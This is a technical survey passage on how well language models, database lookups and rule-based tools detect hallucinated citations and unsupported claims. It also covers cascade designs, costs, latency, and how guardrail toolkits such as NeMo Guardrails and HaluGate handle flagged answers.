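A model without database access can't recognise a paper that appeared after its training, and many models classify unfamiliar papers as invented. On genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 0.411 to 0.759, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.146 to 0.763.

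A comparison of two OpenAI models supports this explanation. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024 and GPT-5.4's in August 2025. For genuine papers from 2024, the false positive rate was 56% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for GPT-5.4. For papers from 2025, the rates were 99% and 57%. Later training data helps, but GPT-5.4 still rejected more than a quarter of the 2024 papers, all of which were published before its training data ended.

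Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did much better. In the May run, their false positive rates on the recent papers were 0.120 and 0.073, almost the same as on the older ones. The models may have seen some of these papers in training, so the researchers tested their recall by giving each model only a paper's title and year and asking for its authors and venue. Opus accepted 84% of the genuine papers whose authors it couldn't name, so memory probably doesn't explain most of its result. Sonnet accepted only 50% of such papers, compared with 87% of those it could recall.

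Even these two models fail on very new work. The benchmark includes 35 real preprints from February 2026, later than any tested model's training data, and 15 of the 18 checkers flagged every one. On a set of real biomedical papers from 2026, nearly all the models flagged more than 95%. In 89% of those false alarms, the model's stated reason was the date, for example that 2026 was in the future.

The researchers tried reminding the models that their knowledge has a cutoff and that they should answer "uncertain" when in doubt. GPT-5.1 then wrongly flagged none of the recent papers it judged, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent references and 53% of the old ones. Sonnet did so for 49% and 9%. Looking references up in a current database is the more natural remedy, although databases can take weeks or months to add a new preprint.

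### Which errors models and rules catch

The table compares GPT-5.1 without tools and bibtex-updater on the 11 types of error that the researchers could trace to real incidents.

| Error | GPT-5.1 | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| DOI that doesn't exist | 100% | 100% |
| Invented venue | 100% | 44% |
| Placeholder authors, such as "John Doe" | 100% | 100% |
| Publication year in the future | 100% | 100% |
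| Real authors with an invented title | 89% | 100% |
| Real paper, wrong venue | 85% | 45% |
| Real title, another paper's authors | 45% | 99% |
| Preprint cited as a conference paper | 74% | 68% |
| Real DOI with invented title and authors | 100% | 100% |
| Title that differs from a real one by a word or two | 58% | 88% |
| Entirely invented but plausible paper | 93% | 100% |

Swapped authors and near-miss titles were the hardest types for most models to catch. The median model caught about half of the swapped author lists and two thirds of the near-miss titles, but around 80% or more of every other type in the table. A model can detect an odd venue from general knowledge of the field, but to detect the wrong authors on a real title, it must have memorised who wrote the paper. A program can easily check the authors against a database.

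bibtex-updater is weaker on venues. Databases often don't distinguish clearly between a preprint and its published version, and the tool passes a reference when it can't decide. It also caught only 22% of references that left out some of a paper's authors, one of three further types that the researchers included without a documented case.

A model given a tool's output can do worse than the tool alone. With bibtex-updater's output in its prompt, GPT-5.1 caught only 48% of the swapped author lists, while the tool alone caught 99%. GPT-5.1 tended to treat the mismatches as database errors.

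The 99% may not hold for real mistakes. On the ChatGPT references, bibtex-updater caught all 139 invented articles but only 3 of the 12 real articles cited with the wrong authors. *HALLMARK*'s program replaces the whole author list with another paper's, while a chatbot may get only a name or two wrong. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest artificial errors can be easier to catch than real ones.

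Simple rules can catch some citation errors without a model or bibliographic search. *HALLMARK* includes an optional set of checks for DOIs that don't resolve, impossible years and placeholder names. They add about 5 percentage points to the overall detection rate and about 18 points to the rate for the easiest error types. The identifier lookup in the main table includes these checks, and without them it would catch only references with a false DOI. More than half of the genuine references have no DOI, so the lookup can't confirm them.

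The accuracy of such rules depends on the literature they check. One rule, which flags any year before 1900, causes no errors in a collection of recent machine-learning papers but would flag genuine citations in a history of mathematics.

### What Sonnet adds to the rule-based tool

In the best-performing setup in the main table, bibtex-updater settles the references it can and sends the rest to Sonnet 4.6, which can make up to five lookups for each. The tool settled 882 of the 1,119 references and sent the other 237 to Sonnet, which labeled 151 false and 2 genuine and left 84 undecided.

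The detection rate of 0.990 counts undecided references as flagged, so 235 of the 237 were flagged. Flagging all 237 without using Sonnet would have caught at least as many false references and raised the false positive rate from 0.037 to at most 0.041. When GPT-5.1 replaced Sonnet, it cleared 11 references and the detection rate fell to 0.974, which means nearly all of the 11 were false.

On this set, the improvement over bibtex-updater alone comes almost entirely from flagging its undecided references instead of letting them through. The tool alone had a false positive rate of 0.140 when its undecided references were flagged, but in the run with Sonnet it accepted more references as genuine before passing any to Sonnet, possibly because the databases responded more reliably.

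Sonnet helped more on a set that included 152 genuine biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023. bibtex-updater's rules suit machine-learning references, and it left 71% of these papers undecided. Sonnet accepted roughly nine in ten of those as genuine. The combined system decided every case, with a detection rate of 0.975 and a false positive rate of 0.189. bibtex-updater alone had rates of 0.777 and 0.112 when undecided references were counted as genuine. A second model is therefore most useful where the first stage leaves many genuine references undecided.

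### Cost, delay and review time

*HALLMARK* recorded how long each check took and estimated its cost from list prices.

| Checker | Median delay per reference | Delay exceeded by the slowest 10% | Estimated cost per 1,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0 s | 2.7 s | $1.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 s | 9.2 s | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.4 s | 14.8 s | $0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0 s | 20.4 s | At least $3.30 |
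| GPT-5.1 with database access | 9.2 s | 19.3 s | $5.61 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a tool | 9.6 s | 14.1 s | $13.25 |

The delays are only roughly comparable, because the researchers timed Gemini and GPT-5.1 with database access on a different set of references. Neither the identifier lookup nor bibtex-updater has model fees. The lookup took about a second on average, and bibtex-updater took about 2.4 seconds per reference when its database access worked well.

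The paper gives no price for bibtex-updater followed by Sonnet. The tool passed 237 of the 1,119 references on to Sonnet. If each of those cost as much as a reference in the last row, the combination would cost about $2.80 per 1,000 references checked. An ordinary bibliography would probably cost less to check, since most of the references passed on in this set were false and an ordinary bibliography would contain fewer of those.

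These costs are small compared with the time people spend reviewing false alarms. The researchers estimate that a conference the size of NeurIPS receives about half a million references, from 10,000 submissions with 50 references each. Sonnet could check them for about $1,500. If 2% were false, Sonnet would also flag about 79,000 genuine references, which would take more than 2,600 hours to review at two minutes each. Running bibtex-updater followed by Sonnet would reduce this to about 18,000 genuine references and 600 hours.

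Four smaller models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, flagged more than 95% of all references, so someone would have to check nearly all of them by hand.

### What counts as a hallucinated citation

A reference to a real paper that names the wrong conference is inaccurate, but a reader can still find the paper. Conferences disagree about whether this is a hallucination. According to *HALLMARK*, ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found, and they exclude swapped authors and incorrect venues. ICLR also counted "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, a conference on language processing, rejected previously accepted papers over hallucinated references, but *HALLMARK* notes that ACL's statement doesn't define the term.

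Researchers also define hallucinated citations differently. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* counts only titles that don't exist. *CiteAudit* (2026), another test of citation checkers, ignores missing page numbers and formatting differences as long as the cited work can still be identified. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* uses a much broader definition that includes real sources that don't support the claim.

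To see how much this matters, *HALLMARK* rescored 20 checkers on a second set of 831 references, varying the treatment of four types of error that misdescribe a real paper: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a published paper, a preprint with the wrong venue and year, and an incomplete author list. It first counted these as hallucinations, then left them out, and finally counted a flag on one as a false accusation. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which combine all four counts of right and wrong verdicts. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

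| Checker | Counted as hallucinations | Left out | Flags counted as false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater followed by Sonnet 4.6 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.427 | 0.517 | 0.459 |

Under the strictest definition, bibtex-updater alone ranks first. With Sonnet added, the system flagged 99% of the real but misdescribed papers, up from 60%. The combined system is therefore useful for proofreading, but a conference that used it to look for invented papers would wrongly accuse more authors than if it used bibtex-updater alone.

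Scores on these four types also partly reflect how the researchers made the altered references. A simple classifier given only features such as the year, the length of each field and which fields were present caught 47% of them in the main set, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. It didn't look anything up, so it must have relied on differences in form between the altered references and the genuine ones.

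The rescoring probably still counts too much as hallucination for ICML's purposes. *HALLMARK* describes the other ten types as citations of works that don't exist, but its program creates swapped authors, future years and most false DOIs by altering a real reference and keeping its title. Only three types are defined by an invented title, and they make up about a quarter of the false references in the main set. bibtex-updater caught all of those, and GPT-5.1 caught at least 89% of each type. For a conference that cares only about invented papers, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed cases, at least with these two checkers.

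It can be unclear whether a cited paper exists. *GhostCite* (2026) found a cited article that appears in Google Scholar's citation records but in no major academic database. Its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and extensive searches found no copy. The researchers suspect it may be an internal document that outsiders can't read. They also traced an incorrect reference from one prominent paper into later papers that copied it. Repeated citation can therefore create a record of a paper that doesn't exist, and a lookup that accepts such records would pass the false citation.

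### Real papers that don't support the claim

All the checkers in *HALLMARK* examine only the details of a reference, so they would pass an accurate reference to a real paper even if that paper said the opposite of the sentence citing it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats this kind of mismatch as a separate problem from invented references, and as a case of verification against a supplied text, in this case the cited paper.

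*OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured both problems in answers that three models gave to unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost all the citations had real identifiers, though one model often invented clinical trial numbers. A judge model then assessed the 4,649 real citations and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim they accompanied, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%, so the exact share is uncertain, but by either estimate hundreds of citations to the wrong paper would pass a lookup. Unsolved questions may be an unusually hard case because no paper fully answers them.

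Searching for papers before citing them seems to reduce the most serious errors. *MagTrace* (2026) asked models about the magnetic order of materials and compared each claim with the abstract of the paper cited for it. When the model answered from memory, the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of 122 cases, or 17%. The rate fell to 5% with a single search and to 7% when an agent could search repeatedly. These figures leave out papers without a readable abstract, which were common among the citations from memory. An abstract also omits most of a paper's findings, so a judge may be unable to confirm a correct citation without the full text.

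Models can catch at least the clearer citation errors. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a model that checks the citations in a draft. To test it, the researchers pointed some citations at the wrong papers. For example, a sentence about robust loss functions cited work on a different technique. In three runs, the model flagged every planted error and none of the untouched citations. The result is promising, but the test was small, and a citation that only partly supports its claim, the most common kind in *OpenBioRQ*, is harder to judge than one that points to the wrong paper.

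## Combining cheap and expensive checks under a time and cost budget

In *HALLMARK*, the best citation checker used rules and database lookups to settle most references and sent only the rest to a language model. Operators usually combine checks this way to save money, because a model check costs about a hundred times as much as a rule-based one, by the paper's estimate. Combining checks also changes which errors get caught, depending on how the operator combines the verdicts and whether the checks make the same mistakes.

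### Either, both or in sequence

An operator who runs two checks on every claim needs a rule for when they disagree. The "either" rule flags a claim if at least one check flags it, and the "both" rule flags it only if both do. Suppose the cheap check has a detection rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the expensive one has rates of 0.8 and 0.10, and their errors are independent. The "either" rule misses a false claim only if both checks miss it, so it catches 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90% of false claims. It also wrongly flags 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5% of true claims. The "both" rule catches 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of false claims and wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of true ones.

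| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision if 2% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 0.50 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Expensive check alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Either flags | 0.90 | 0.145 | 11% |
| Both flag | 0.40 | 0.005 | 62% |

Models often share mistakes, so these figures are optimistic for two checks that both rely on models. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses:

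share missed by both = m₁·m₂ + φ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

With φ = 0.3, 16% of false claims get past both checks instead of 10%, so the "either" rule's detection rate falls to 0.84. The same correlation raises the "both" rule's false positive rate from 0.005 to about 0.025 and lowers its precision at the 2% base rate from 62% to about 28%.

A cascade runs the expensive check on only some of the claims. If the cheap check costs c₁ per claim, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cascade escalates a share e of the claims, the expected cost per claim is:

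c₁ + e·c₂

The cascade costs less than the expensive check alone only if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) extends the formula to longer cascades by multiplying each check's cost by the share of items that reach it. In its example, the first check passes on 42.6% of questions, and the cascade costs about 72% as much as running every check.

Some cascades give the same verdicts as the "either" and "both" rules. If the cheap check's passes are final and only its flags go to the expensive check, a claim is flagged only when both checks flag it. With the rates in the table and 2% of claims false, the expensive check would run on just 5.9% of claims, but half of the false claims would already have passed. If the cheap check's flags are final and its passes go to the expensive check, the result is the "either" rule, and the expensive check has to run on 94.1% of claims. So when errors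 are rare, a cascade can remove false alarms by running the expensive check on a small share of claims, but catching more errors requires running it on nearly all of them.

Most cascades fall between these two. The cheap check produces a score, the operator treats very high and very low scores as final, and the claims in the middle go on. If the first stage accepts a share a of the false claims and escalates a share s, and the second stage misses a share m of those it receives:

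miss rate = a + s·m

With a = 0.15, s = 0.35 and m = 0.20, the cascade misses 22% of false claims. A perfect second stage would only bring this down to 15%, because it never receives the claims that the first stage accepted. The second stage may also miss more of the escalated false claims than it does of false claims overall, since escalated claims are usually harder.

### Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims

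Do Rosario and Atef give real figures for such a cascade. They took 495 human-labelled claims from LLM-AggreFact, 45 from each of its 11 datasets. Annotators had labelled 198 of the claims unsupported. They gave each claim and its source text to Jev, the decision model, and to the frontier model GPT-6 Astra. The last row of the table is a theoretical limit, since it assumes someone already knows which of Jev's verdicts are wrong.

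| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.27% | 23.2% | $0.048 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.83% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, more reasoning | 74.11% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Escalating exactly the claims Jev gets wrong | 82.91% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

Astra cost 187 times as much as Jev for almost the same balanced accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 points in Jev's.

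The gap in miss rates is clearer. Astra caught more unsupported claims, but by the paper's counts it also flagged 79 of the 297 supported ones, while Jev flagged 54. If only 2% of claims were unsupported and these rates held, using Astra instead of Jev on 1,000 claims would cost about $9 more and catch about two more unsupported claims. It would also raise about 80 more false alarms, which would cost far more to review than the model costs to run.

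The two models' errors overlap heavily. Both missed 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev alone missed another 22, and Astra alone missed another 4. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only six or seven. The "either" rule would have caught just four more unsupported claims than Astra alone, while raising false alarms from 79 to 91.

The cascade kept Jev's verdict when its probability was close enough to 0 or 1, and otherwise used Astra's. Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on some of the claims and scored it on the others, over 200 different ways of dividing them. The cost formula gives the share escalated:

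0.048 + e × 8.93 = 2.92, so e ≈ 0.32

The paper reports a slightly lower share, 29.9%. The escalated claims cost more than average to check, probably because they came with longer texts.

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra alone and was about as accurate, but its miss rate for unsupported claims was five percentage points higher because Jev's confident mistakes were never rechecked. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone. Its miss rate was four points lower than Jev's, a marginally statistically significant difference, and the sample was too small to show any gain in accuracy.

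Choosing claims at random worked about as well. When 30.9% of claims went to Astra at random, the cost was $2.81 and the balanced accuracy was 73.36%, too close to Astra's to tell apart with this sample. Any mixture of two equally accurate checkers will have roughly their accuracy, so miss rates are more informative. A random mixture should miss about 20.4% of unsupported claims, and routing the same share by confidence missed 19.2%, so Jev's confidence seems to have helped only a little.

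One reason is that a cascade has to detect when its first stage is wrong, which is harder than telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.868, but its confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.722. For ten claims that it got wrong, its confidence was 1.00 to two decimal places.

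The cascade's reported results also average over quite different systems. In 669 of 1,000 fits, the procedure chose a threshold that escalates 17.2% of claims, and in 253 it chose one that escalates 64.8%. The threshold that escalates 64.8% lowered the miss rate to 13.6%, about the same as Astra's, and cost $6.43 per 1,000 claims. An operator who cares most about misses might prefer it, though the researchers measured this result on the same claims they used to compare thresholds.

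Both researchers work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification and pays for both models. They released their predictions and code and emphasise most of these limits themselves. They didn't measure delay. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes other work in which cascades from Jev to a generative model matched that model at lower cost, although the gains were smaller on some tasks because the two models' errors overlapped.

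Routing can also reduce accuracy. *HalluScan* (2026) chooses a detector based on features such as the question's complexity and the answer's length. It sent 40% of questions to a small entailment model and the rest to methods that compare several answers. This cut average computation by a factor of about 1.7 compared with using semantic entropy every time, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634.

### Errors that the cascade's own records don't show

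A verifier's miss rate depends on which model wrote the answers. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a cascade in which a small model answers, a verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. They used maths problems with an answer key, which identified the wrong answers but was not shown to the verifier.

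When GPT-4o-mini verified answers to school-level problems, it missed 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues think that better models make more convincing mistakes. Users don't necessarily receive more errors from better models, though, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the answering model errs.

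On harder problems answered by a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut the miss rate from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, and Rajput and colleagues argue that escalating so many loses the saving. About 37 of those 46 percentage points were wrong answers, however, so most of the escalation cost came from the small model's errors and not from the verifier's false alarms.

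They then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model in several rounds on the stronger model's corrections, using school-level problems and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. This made the small model worse. Across the rounds, between 14% and 32% of the answers that users would have received were wrong, but the verifier's estimate of this error rate stayed near 3%.

This was a single training run on maths problems with an old, inexpensive verifier, so the gap may be a different size for factual claims. Its cause still applies, though. An operator who counts errors with the same verifier that let them through will miss those errors. Measuring them requires labels from another source, such as people who check a random sample of accepted answers.

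### Searching only when the first check is unsure

The same design can save on searches. Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, describe a system that checks a scientific claim against one document and searches the web only if the document leaves the matter open:

1. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words.
2. The program finds the passage of the document closest in meaning to each fact.
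3. MiniCheck-7B estimates the probability that the passage supports the fact. A score of 0.80 or more counts as supported, and 0.25 or less as refuted.
4. For scores in between, the program searches approved sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, adds what it finds to the passage, and runs MiniCheck again.
5. A language model combines the results into a verdict on the whole claim.

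On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 of 66.7%, compared with 62.0% without the search and 60.7% for MiniCheck on whole sentences. Vinod and Erk report that only "a minority" of facts triggered a search but do not say how much money or time this saved. The lower cut-off also looks risky because MiniCheck estimates only whether the document supports a fact, so a fact that the document never mentions may score below 0.25. The system would then count that fact as refuted without searching, even though a search would help.

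*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own knowledge to decide whether to search. The method measures how strongly the model prefers "true" or "false" as its verdict. It also has the model explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and uses an entailment model to test whether the explanations contradict each other. If the model is certain and its explanations agree, the method answers without searching. If only one of these conditions holds, it runs a targeted search, and if neither holds, it searches repeatedly.

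With GPT-4o, this system had a higher F1 than FIRE on both true and false claims in all three test sets. The largest gains were on claims that require several linked facts, where F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.52 for true claims and from 0.66 to 0.76 for false ones. The paper doesn't report how many searches the system saved. More searching wasn't always better. When one signal was good, targeted search scored higher than repeated search in five of the six comparisons in the paper's table, although the text reverses some of these results.

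A system that searches only when the model is uncertain can't correct the model's high-confidence errors. An operator could also run searches on a small random sample of high-confidence claims to at least estimate how often these errors occur.

### Checking while the reader waits

Guardrail toolkits, which run checks around a language model, differ in whether they show text before checking it by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default that holds back the whole answer until every check finishes. Amazon Bedrock holds back one chunk at a time, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. With streaming checks turned on, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails defaults to showing each chunk before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* warns that if a check fails, the stream stops but the reader has already received the text.

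NeMo's default chunk is 200 tokens, and each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. If the system checks each chunk before showing it, smaller chunks reach the reader sooner but require more checks. In an older version of NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, a 1,024-token text needs five checks with 256-token chunks and 11 with 128-token chunks. Chunks also make factual claims harder to check, because a word like "it" may refer to something before the 50-token overlap.

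Running checks in parallel saves less time than expected. The current version of NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends it for checks that wait for an outside service, but not for checks that keep the local processor busy. In *Grounding Probes*, two detectors running in parallel on separate graphics cards took 1.33 times as long as the slower one should have taken alone.

A cascade may barely shorten the wait for a long answer if the system holds the answer until every claim is checked. Suppose the cascade escalates a third of claims, and escalations are independent. The median claim needs only the fast check, but an answer with 20 claims will almost certainly contain at least one that needs the slow check (the chance is over 99.9%). Even if the cascade escalates only 5% of claims, about 64% of 20-claim answers will have to wait for the slow check.

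The slowest runs of a model-based check can take much longer than the median. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check in the company's toolkit that searches a set of documents and flags unsupported claims. In OpenAI's own tests on 300 statements about company filings, the median delay with GPT-4.1-mini was 7 seconds, but the slowest 5% of checks took more than 43 seconds. With GPT-5, the median was 34 seconds and the slowest 5% took almost nine minutes or longer. The longer wait did not improve accuracy, as GPT-5's AUROC was slightly lower (0.854 compared with 0.876).

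An operator needs a time limit and a rule for checks that don't produce a verdict. OpenAI's and NVIDIA's toolkits handle these failed checks differently. If the model in OpenAI's check returns output that the program can't read, the program treats the answer as unflagged, which can let false claims through. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the program blocks the answer if the checker runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict, which can withhold true claims. In both cases, the operator should count failures separately, since otherwise they look like ordinary passes or flags.

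### HaluGate, stage by stage

HaluGate, which the open-source project vLLM introduced in December 2025, uses small models to keep the delay short enough for live use. It compares an answer with the results of the model's tool calls. In vLLM's example, the tool result gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. The developers measured the delays in the table themselves.

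| Stage | What it does | Median delay | Delay exceeded by the slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Decides whether the question calls for facts | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extraction | Collects the tools' results | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Detector | Marks each token of the answer that the results don't support | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Explainer | Tests whether the results contradict, support or don't mention each marked passage | 18 ms | 42 ms |

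vLLM adds up the columns and gives the total delay as 76 to 162 milliseconds. The higher figure probably overstates the slowest 1% of totals for this workload, because the stages are rarely all slow at once. On the other hand, the explainer runs once for each marked passage, and long sources slow the detector down. It takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 with 16,000.

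If the sentinel classifies a question as non-factual, the answer skips the other stages. vLLM estimated in 2025 that this happens for about 35% of questions, and *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) puts the share at 40–60%. The sentinel classified 96.4% of validation examples correctly, but the answer to any factual question it misclassifies goes unchecked. Its categories also leave gaps, because requests to debug code count as non-factual even though the answer may recommend a package that doesn't exist.

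The detector is much less accurate than the sentinel. Its F1 for unsupported tokens is 59%, and vLLM states that it misses nearly half of hallucinations and a third of its flags are wrong. The explainer removes a flag if it classifies the passage as supported by the source. This is a version of the "both" rule, so it can reduce false alarms but can't recover anything the detector missed. vLLM doesn't give an accuracy figure for the whole system. If the model called no tools, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with, so it labels a factual answer "unverified" instead of passing it without a warning.

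### What happens after a flag

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft production system that at first blocked flagged text and later tried to rewrite it. Three small detectors compare the text with its source. One flags names and other entities that the source lacks, one is an entailment model, and one marks unsupported words. A set of decision trees, trained on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, combines their scores.

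On 1,400 summaries with human labels, the detector that marks words had a precision of 61% and a detection rate of 67%, about the same as GPT-4. It took 1.3 seconds per request, while GPT-4 took 7.9. The paper gives no result for the combined system on these summaries, but it reports a month of production traffic:

| Version | Outputs blocked | Median delay | Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% | Delay exceeded by the slowest 2% |
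|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 3.2% | 1.2 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Detection and rewriting | 0.58% | About 1 s | 2.0 s | 7.1 s |

Only 3.2% of outputs went to GPT-4 for rewriting, so the extra 4.7 seconds appear only in the last column and would have been hidden in an average or even in the figure for the slowest 5%. The developers also accepted weaker rewriting to save time. In a separate test, a prompt that asked for a full analysis fixed 66.0% of hallucinations and produced 587 tokens on average, while one that asked for rewrites of only the faulty sentences fixed 44.7% and produced 130.

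The lower block rate doesn't show that rewriting removed the errors. In a test on 630 points from summaries, the system flagged 25. A human reviewer agreed with 15 of those flags and found that rewriting had fixed 10 of the 15. When GPT-4 judged production traffic, precision was above 80%, but the system had learned from GPT-4's labels, so GPT-4 was likely to agree with it. A rewritten answer can also pass because it drops a claim instead of correcting it, as happened in VERITYGATE.

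Whether to block depends on how often flags are right and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the precision of the flags, L the harm from showing a false claim, and B the harm from withholding a true one. Blocking does less harm than showing the claim if:

p·L > (1 − p)·B

At the 60% precision the human reviewer found, blocking makes sense unless withholding a true claim does at least 1.5 times as much harm as showing a false one. If only 15% of flags are right, showing a false claim has to do nearly six times as much harm as withholding a true one to justify blocking. Many checks have low precision when errors are rare, so a warning will often be better than blocking.

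Most toolkits let the operator decide what happens when an answer fails a check. HaluGate can block the answer, add a warning to the text, notify other software or only keep a record. NeMo can replace the answer with "I don't know the answer to that" or show it with a warning. Bedrock's check against source documents can block an answer or only report the result, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends handling claims that fail the check separately from claims that the evidence doesn't settle. For an unsettled claim, the system might search for more evidence, ask the user a question, decline to answer or pass the claim to a person, but it should never count the claim as supported.

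Human review is usually the scarcest resource, so it is often best to set the threshold by how many flags the reviewers can handle. Reviewers should also check a random sample of passed claims to estimate how many errors the system misses. Microsoft's reported test results cover only the 25 flagged points, so they don't show how many errors were missed among the other 605. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen passed claims and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed claims are false.
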